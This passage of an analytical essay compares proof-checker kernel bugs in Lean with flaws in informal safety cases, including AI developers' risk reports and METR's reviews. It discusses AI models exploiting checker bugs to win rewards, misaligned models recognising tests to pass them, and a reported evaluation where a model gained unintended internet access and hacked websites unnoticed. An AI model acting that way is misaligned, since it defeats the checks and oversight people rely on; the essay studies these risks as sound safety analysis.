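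A larger kernel gives programmers more places to make mistakes, so De Moura's point that the bug was only a programming mistake does not answer Paulson. De Moura's better answer is that Lean stores each proof as a complete object that other people's programs can check. A June talk by Lean (2026) argued that disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither kernel would catch alone.

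Paulson was unimpressed by this too. Storing such proofs takes a lot of memory, and he compared it to "driving everywhere pulling a spare car on a trailer behind you". He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. In the Collatz case, both the proof assistant and the independent checker failed.

Two days later, de Moura's postmortem gave some examples. A second checker, Nanoda, had caught every mistake that Selsam found in the official kernel. People had gone looking for these faults, so Paulson can still say that nobody has named a seriously intended proof that mathematicians would have wrongly believed without a second checker. But there would be few such cases to report if honest proofs hardly ever run into kernel bugs.

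### Accidents and searches

The usual argument for a second checker is arithmetical. Suppose that two checkers, A and B, each wrongly accept one faulty proof in a thousand. The chance that both accept the same faulty proof is

P(A accepts it) × P(B accepts it, given that A does).

If their failures are unrelated, the second factor is also 1 in 1,000, and the product is one in a million. But if B's developers copied some difficult code from A, B might repeat half of A's mistakes. The product would then be 1 in 2,000, 500 times higher. Lean4lean repeated the Collatz fault for this reason. Even teams that share no code may make mistakes in the same places, because some parts of the job are hard for everyone. Breitner says the code for nested types involves "hairy bookkeeping", which makes it a likely place for bugs.

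Even when the failures are unrelated, the one in a million applies only to a faulty proof that somebody produces by accident. Suppose instead that an AI system keeps generating faulty proofs until one passes both checkers. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of N attempts passes is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ᴺ.

This probability is about 63% for a million attempts and more than 99% for five million. A reader sees only the attempt that passed and may think it has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. But if the theorem is false, the proof must be wrong, however rarely the checkers fail.

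Someone deliberately looking for a false proof that passes needs far fewer attempts, because they can study the checkers' code. The argument for a second checker requires the two checkers' faults to be unrelated. The faults in Lean's kernel and in nanoda were unrelated, and one file still got past both. Someone who knows where the faults are needs only one false proof that every checker will accept, so the error rate for typical proofs is irrelevant to them.

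Additional checkers also make a search harder. De Moura points out that the Collatz file needed two bugs in two programs, and that an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. The best checker for this purpose is one the searcher could not try beforehand. A formal proof remains available after publication, so it has to pass later kernels as well as the ones its author tested it on, and Kumar's proof lasted three days.

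A search of this kind can happen without bad intentions. AI companies can train models by rewarding them whenever Lean accepts a proof, and a model that happens on a fault will be rewarded for using it. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being asked to, only "publicity stunts" that made it look that way. Max, who wrote the soundness-bug post with Thomas, expects it to happen because reinforcement learning often produces models that cheat. Thomas, who reviews Lean metaprograms for a living, agrees that some model will cheat but doubts that it would fool people for long.

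They have bet $256 on it. Max wins if, within a year of the post, an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result passes the recommended checks and at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it, but nobody discovers that it is flawed for at least 48 hours. The flaw could be a bug or a subtly wrong statement. Thomas argues that an exploit has to look normal however it is inspected, and few can. For instance, anyone who writes out the bad declaration from the Collatz file as ordinary Lean code gets an error before it reaches the kernel. Thomas is more worried about a small exploit inside an enormous file. Nobody can read 100 million lines of proof, so the inspection would have to be automatic.

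### Comparison and verified kernels

Lean's developers recommend the tool comparator for checking a possibly dishonest proof against a trusted statement. Comparator runs the untrusted file in an isolated environment and exports the finished proof as plain data for a kernel to recheck. This protects against hidden programs and altered notation, which can make a line that appears to state Fermat's theorem mean something else. It does not protect against a bug in the kernel, and Lean's release note of 28 July 2026 confirms that the Collatz fault could get past comparator. Comparator's public website now also runs nanoda by default.

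A more thorough remedy is to prove that the kernel itself is correct. Mario Carneiro had been working on this for years with lean4lean, but the proof did not yet cover inductive types. De Moura says that finishing that part would have exposed the Collatz bug. On 30 July Breitner began a different approach, a checker that would justify its every step in terms of set theory, but he abandoned it because the extra bookkeeping made it too slow. The work did produce a tool that constructs any of Lean's inductive types from a handful of basic ones and proves that the constructed types obey the expected rules, a method very close to Paulson's "honest toil".

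Con-leche followed, with Claude writing both the kernel and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that its statements are all true of some collection of sets. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche can never accept one if the set theory is consistent. The guarantee covers every possible file, so it rules out contradictions found by search as well as by accident. Con-leche provides this guarantee without losing speed. It checks Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

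Some trust is still necessary. The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so a fault in the official kernel could in principle have let through a bad proof about con-leche, although people can run the same proof through other kernels. Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, and Claude's testing of a verified compression library exposed a memory fault in the runtime. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and proved that this version, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Lean's runtime and Rust's are very unlikely to share the same bug. Lean now comes with con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean, and one command runs them all. De Moura warns that the current method of rechecking will not scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

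None of these kernels can check whether a formal statement expresses the intended claim. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. The formal version required that subtracting the even number from the sum of two primes leave 0, rather than that the two be equal. Lean's natural numbers cannot be negative, so 6 − 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the condition for 20 and for every other even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, since it was a valid proof of the misstated version.

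## What the record implies for informal safety arguments

When people decide whether an aircraft, a nuclear waste store or an AI model is safe enough to use, they usually rely on a long written argument that no machine has checked. Engineers call such an argument a safety case if it is structured and backed by evidence. The experts who approve a safety case do much the same job as the referees of a mathematics paper, but their job is harder because the conclusion is about the world rather than mathematical objects.

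### Claims, sub-claims and evidence

A safety case starts with a main claim, such as that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The author repeatedly divides this claim into narrower sub-claims until test results, calculations or operating records can support each one directly. The argument can fail because the evidence does not support a sub-claim, or because the sub-claims are all true but do not together establish the claim above them.

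Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a recent example. One part argues, in eight claims, that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which roughly means acting in ways that a fully informed person would find unethical or clearly objectionable. The third claim is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that appears across a broad range of situations without Anthropic knowing about it. Its four sub-claims concern experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, how Anthropic trained these models, and tests of the finished models.

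The report divides misalignment into known, unknown and pervasive, and unknown and limited to particular contexts. For each type,

expected harm = chance that it occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

The total risk is the sum of the three results. The arithmetic is simple, and nearly all the difficulty is in estimating the quantities.

Anthropic released its first argument of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), in October 2025. The report concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic has published several more since then. In September 2026, Cotra wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that no AI company's public safety claims covered all the important questions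 about losing control of AI.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose that a safety case puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, warn against simply adopting this figure, because it is the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. Let X be the disaster, and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

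The safety case supplies only P(X | A). Suppose also that there is a 1% chance of a flaw in the argument, and that the chance of disaster if there is a flaw is one in a thousand. The formula gives

(0.000000001 × 0.99) + (0.001 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00001,

or about one in 100,000. That is some 10,000 times the stated figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter:

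| Change to the example | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 |
| The safety case gives one in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 |
| The chance of a flaw is 0.1% | 1 in a million |
| The risk given a flaw is 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

The probability that a safety case's writers worked hardest to calculate has almost no effect on the overall risk estimate if their argument could be flawed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this point to courts ruling on risky experiments. It mentions the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A judge could treat 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻¹² as the same number, because any realistic chance of a flaw in the argument would be far larger than either.

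A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Error rates for mathematics papers are higher, but most of the errors counted don't invalidate the theorem. Anyone using the formula therefore has to define "flaw" the same way for both inputs. Suppose 30% of safety cases contain some flaw, but only one flaw in 30 affects safety. The risk given a flaw then falls from one in a thousand to about one in 30,000, and the answer is still one in 100,000. Combining the 30% with one in a thousand would make the risk look 30 times too high.

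The hardest input to estimate is the risk of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what that risk is for a particle collider. A flaw in a safety argument does not show that the activity is dangerous. Critics worried that the formula might forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless. Ord and colleagues reply that if there is no plausible way for dropping the pencil to destroy the world, not dropping it seems just as likely to cause that disaster.

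They also apply the formula to their own paper. In their example, the correction raises a risk estimate from one in a billion to one in a million. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the original figure should stand, the weighted average is about one in ten million, a hundred times the original figure.

One of their examples is the safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. A key analysis put the risk of converting the Earth into an exotic form of matter below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the analysis was estimating.

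The safety argument for the collider had a flaw. It relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody would be here to look at the evidence if the Earth had not survived, so its survival shows less than it seems to. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected analysis gave a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the error was repairable and the conclusion still held.

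The correction matters much less when the stated risk is larger. If the argument had put the risk at 1%, the same flaw would hardly change the result. AI developers' reports mostly use words instead of numbers, but Anthropic made a similar adjustment in August. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic's claims led to a rating of "very low", which the company raised to "low" because of increased uncertainty.

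### Flaws in real safety cases

Two reviewers checked three published safety cases for fallacies in a study that Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) presented at a system safety conference. They did not try to judge whether the systems were safe. One case covered a proposal to fly aircraft closer together vertically over Europe, another a Swiss store for radioactive waste, and the third a unified system of European air traffic control.

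| Safety case | Pages reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation of aircraft | 9 | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste store | 22 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| European air traffic control | 2 | 10 | 8 | 14 |

The count of 29 fallacies is inflated, because 15 of them are instances of one inference that the argument repeated. Counting that inference once leaves 15 fallacies in total. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, gives as its example the claim that there is enough evidence that the design of flight crew training is valid. The argument offers four premises for this claim, but only one is about validity. The other three state only that someone has specified parts of the training.

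The air traffic case had a different flaw. Its conclusion that the whole airspace is safe rested on each region being safe, but it did not cover what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. The same problem arises when people combine two verified programs whose proofs rely on different assumptions.

These faults resemble gaps in a proof, since the missing support might exist. The reviewers had no special expertise in the systems, and both air traffic cases were preliminary, so an expert might have filled some of the gaps easily. The disagreement between reviewers is more worrying, since a single reviewer would evidently have missed a lot. They agreed on only four of the 29 fallacies, partly because Reviewer A stopped marking the repeated inference after the first few times. Each found two cases of ambiguous language, but not the same two.

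The Nimrod case shows how serious the consequences of a flawed safety argument can be. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the government's inquiry, found that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss.

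The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. An independent adviser offers little protection if they share that assumption with everyone else. In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) described a culture of "paper safety", with safety cases that were too long, obscurely worded and written without enough input from operators. His inquiry had recommended calling them "risk cases" instead.

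Neither source shows how often safety cases are flawed. Greenwell and colleagues picked cases that non-experts could follow, and Haddon-Cave examined the Nimrod case because the aircraft had crashed. Nobody knows how many equally bad safety cases did no harm only because the system happened to be safe.

### Outside reviews of AI risk reports

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. It mostly agreed with their conclusions but criticized the arguments for them.

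METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's safety case for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, but it found significant problems with the reasoning for three of the four key claims and about three of the eight ways Anthropic thought the model might cause a catastrophe. METR was uncertain about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, and Anthropic had not analysed this in depth. METR also found little evidence to rule out the model having stronger abilities than Anthropic had seen.

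Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate scientific research to a dangerous degree, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 employees could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%.

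Five of the 16 participants had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic followed up only with those five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because neither its own evaluations nor months of public use had given any sign that the model could automate such research.

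This resembles what formalizers often find, a faulty argument for a conclusion that seems true. But a formalizer can replace the faulty proof and finish with a theorem, whereas METR replaced a weak argument with a record of nothing having gone wrong. The people responsible for the Nimrod relied on the same kind of evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on the claim. If thousands of users cannot get a model to do a researcher's job, it probably cannot do that job yet. Months without a catastrophe are much weaker evidence that a rare disaster won't happen, since even 1,000 independent trials without a failure only put the risk per trial below about 3 in 1,000.

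By November, METR had become less comfortable with the conclusions as well. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Other commentators looked at whether safeguards had worked as claimed. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous uses, and had revised an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks as a result. Mowshowitz mentions an evaluation in which a model had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases. Anthropic did not notice until events at OpenAI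 prompted a review of old records, which Mowshowitz cites as evidence against the argument that Anthropic's monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour. A post on Redwood Research's blog questions a related claim, that Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview would probably have detected misalignment. It adds that the assessment was not crucial, because models at that level seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

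The reviewers were not entirely independent. Anthropic could veto METR's reviews in early 2026, although it redacted nothing from the one about research automation. It could also veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covered the August report and was based only on the company's internal version. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's.

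### Where the comparison with mathematics breaks down

A safety argument can fail in more ways than a proof can, because its premises are about the world. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Ord and colleagues explain that the designers understood the relevant theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. The prediction would therefore have been just as wrong even if all the arithmetic was correct.

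The people who write and review AI safety arguments also lack the kind of agreed definitions that number theorists have for terms such as "prime". A reviewer cannot find a counterexample to a claim with no definite meaning. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims about this are too imprecise to verify or disprove.

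An AI system may also be an adversary. Suppose a misaligned model has a 20% chance of giving itself away in each of 20 independent tests. The chance that it passes them all is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. But if the model recognizes tests and behaves well in them, it will pass all 20 and would pass another hundred. Similarly, rerunning a proof checker won't catch a false proof that someone found by searching for one that fools it.

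The record suggests that safety arguments contain more serious errors than published theorems do. The computer science cases produced most of the fatal errors, and they are probably a better guide than the mathematical ones because, like safety arguments, they concern things that people design and then try to prove safe.

One advantage safety engineers have over mathematicians is that they can use several independent arguments, any one of which would be enough. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes the collider produced would quickly decay. If they did not decay, they would be unable to lose their electric charge, and similar black holes produced by cosmic rays would already have become trapped in the Earth and other bodies. If that was wrong too, either the black holes would grow too slowly to consume the Earth in its lifetime, or astronomers would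 see dense stars dying young, which they do not. A flaw in one of these arguments does not invalidate the others, whereas a proof usually fails if any essential step fails.

As with proof checkers, the advantage shrinks if the arguments share a weak point, and those in Anthropic's August report share at least one. The report's first claim is that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Mowshowitz notes that, according to the report itself, many of the other claims would fail if this one did.

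Engineers can also leave a margin for error. Cryptographers kept the Dilithium signature scheme unchanged after its security proof turned out to be wrong, because a weaker bound was still good enough. Similarly, a safety case that needs a filter to stop 90% of attacks can still hold if the filter turns out to stop 95% rather than 99%. If a safety argument cannot be repaired, engineers can change the system, for example by adding a safeguard or restricting its use, whereas mathematicians with a false theorem can only change the theorem.

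### The case for formal guarantees

Some researchers want to replace as much of the informal argument as possible with proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose a family of methods with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
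- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model, or that the probability of a violation is below a stated limit.

Suppose, for example, an AI system controls the gate of a dam, and the specification is that water must never reach the top. In the world model, the water rises by at most 2 cm a minute when the gate is shut and does not rise when it is open. A small program checks the level every ten minutes. If the water is within 25 cm of the top, the program overrides the AI system and holds the gate open until the next check.

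The proof takes two steps. If the water is more than 25 cm from the top at a check, it can rise by at most 20 cm before the next check, so it stays more than 5 cm from the top. If the water is closer than that, the gate opens and the water stops rising. So water that starts below the top never reaches it.

This proof does not depend on how the AI system works or what it is trying to do, which is the main attraction of formal guarantees. Tests cover only the situations somebody tried, and a clever system may recognize when it is being tested, but the theorem covers every command the system could issue. People also do not have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

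The main objection is that nobody can prove the other two components right. If a storm makes the water rise by 3 cm a minute, it can rise 30 cm between checks and flow over the dam, even if the proof has no errors. The specification is also incomplete, because it ignores the people downstream, whom the program might flood by opening the gate. The seL4 team found about 150 bugs in the abstract specification of one small operating system kernel, and a specification of "harm to people" would be far harder to write.

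Fetzer made essentially this objection to program verification in 1988. Andrew Dickson renewed it for AI in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model and measure precisely enough. In Ord and colleagues' notation, a formal guarantee gives P(X | A), where A now includes the assumption that the world model is adequate. A proof that the chance of disaster is below one in a billion therefore needs the same correction as any other argument.

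Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a guarantee is relative to its world model. A model can still be useful if it errs on the side of caution. The reservoir's 25 cm threshold allows for the water rising by up to 2.5 cm a minute, a rate engineers can compare with rainfall records. A wrong assumption is also easier to find when someone has written it down as a number. CompCert's record supports this reply, since its model of a processor was wrong in places but the compiler's verified optimizations held up very well in tests.

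The verifier looks like much less of an obstacle than it did in 2024. AI systems have since written machine-checked proofs about the Signal protocol and more than a hundred software libraries, which shows that proofs about large programs no longer require decades of expert work. Those programs have fairly clear specifications. Proving something similar about a large neural network is harder because nobody has a specification for most of what it does. A small program that limits the network's actions, like the one at the dam, avoids this problem where the dangerous actions are easy to define.

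Cotra argues that the field first needs far more concrete evidence about the risk of loss of human control, and describes the work as closer to science than to verifying claims. If so, a complete formal guarantee against this risk is not yet possible, though proofs about individual safeguards are possible.

### What a proof assistant could check

The three older safety cases contain 45 fallacies, counting every repetition, and these give a rough idea of what formalization could catch.

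| Type of fault | Number | What would happen in a proof assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons that do not support the claim, or support a different one | 19 | The step would fail |
| Inferring that the whole is safe because the parts are | 2 | The step would fail |
| Ambiguous or misleading language | 10 | The author would have to choose a definition |
| Too little evidence, or key evidence left out | 9 | The author could assume the claim, and the proof would pass |
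| Irrelevant points | 5 | The proof would pass without them |

Nearly half of the faults are inferences that a kernel would reject, although most of those are the same inference about supporting evidence. An author could get past the rejection by adding the missing link as an assumption, but reviewers would then at least see it in a list of assumptions, where "specified training is valid training" would look odd.

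A kernel cannot check whether evidence is strong enough. An author who concludes from 1,000 successful tests that a system is reliable has to assume some rule that connects tests with reliability, and the kernel will accept that rule even if it is bad.

The survey about Opus 4.6 contains both kinds of problem. If 15 employees put a probability below 50%, it does not follow that the probability is very low, even if all 15 are right. A proof assistant would have rejected that inference. But if somebody had entered the sixteenth employee's answer as "below 50%", the proof assistant would not have detected that this employee never answered the question.

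Completeness is another limit. Flyspeck could prove that its list of tame graphs was complete because "tame graph" has an exact definition. Anthropic lists eight ways a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe, but has no definition from which to prove that there isn't a ninth. Reviewers disagree about how much this matters. METR accepted that low risk from all eight indicates low risk overall, but Mowshowitz rejects the August report's claim that its list of threats is sufficient.

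The scheme that Ord and colleagues use to classify errors helps to show how much a formal check is worth. An argument is sound only if its theory is adequate (T), its model is adequate (M) and its calculations are correct (C). They give the chance of this as

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

Suppose, for illustration, that these are 99.9%, 98% and 99%. The product is about 96.9%, which leaves a 3.1% chance of a flaw. If formalization makes the calculations certain, that chance falls by about a third, to 2.1%, and further checking of the same calculations cannot lower it any more. Formalizing an argument may also expose a bad model, as it did for seL4's specification, but only where the model conflicts with something else people have written down.

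Formalization can do more for the software that enforces a safeguard. A safety case may include the claim that an AI system under test cannot reach the internet. Engineers can state this precisely as a property of the program that isolates the system, much like seL4's theorem that one program cannot change another's data without permission. A proof could rule out some of the faults that give a model unintended internet access, provided people run the configuration the proof covers.
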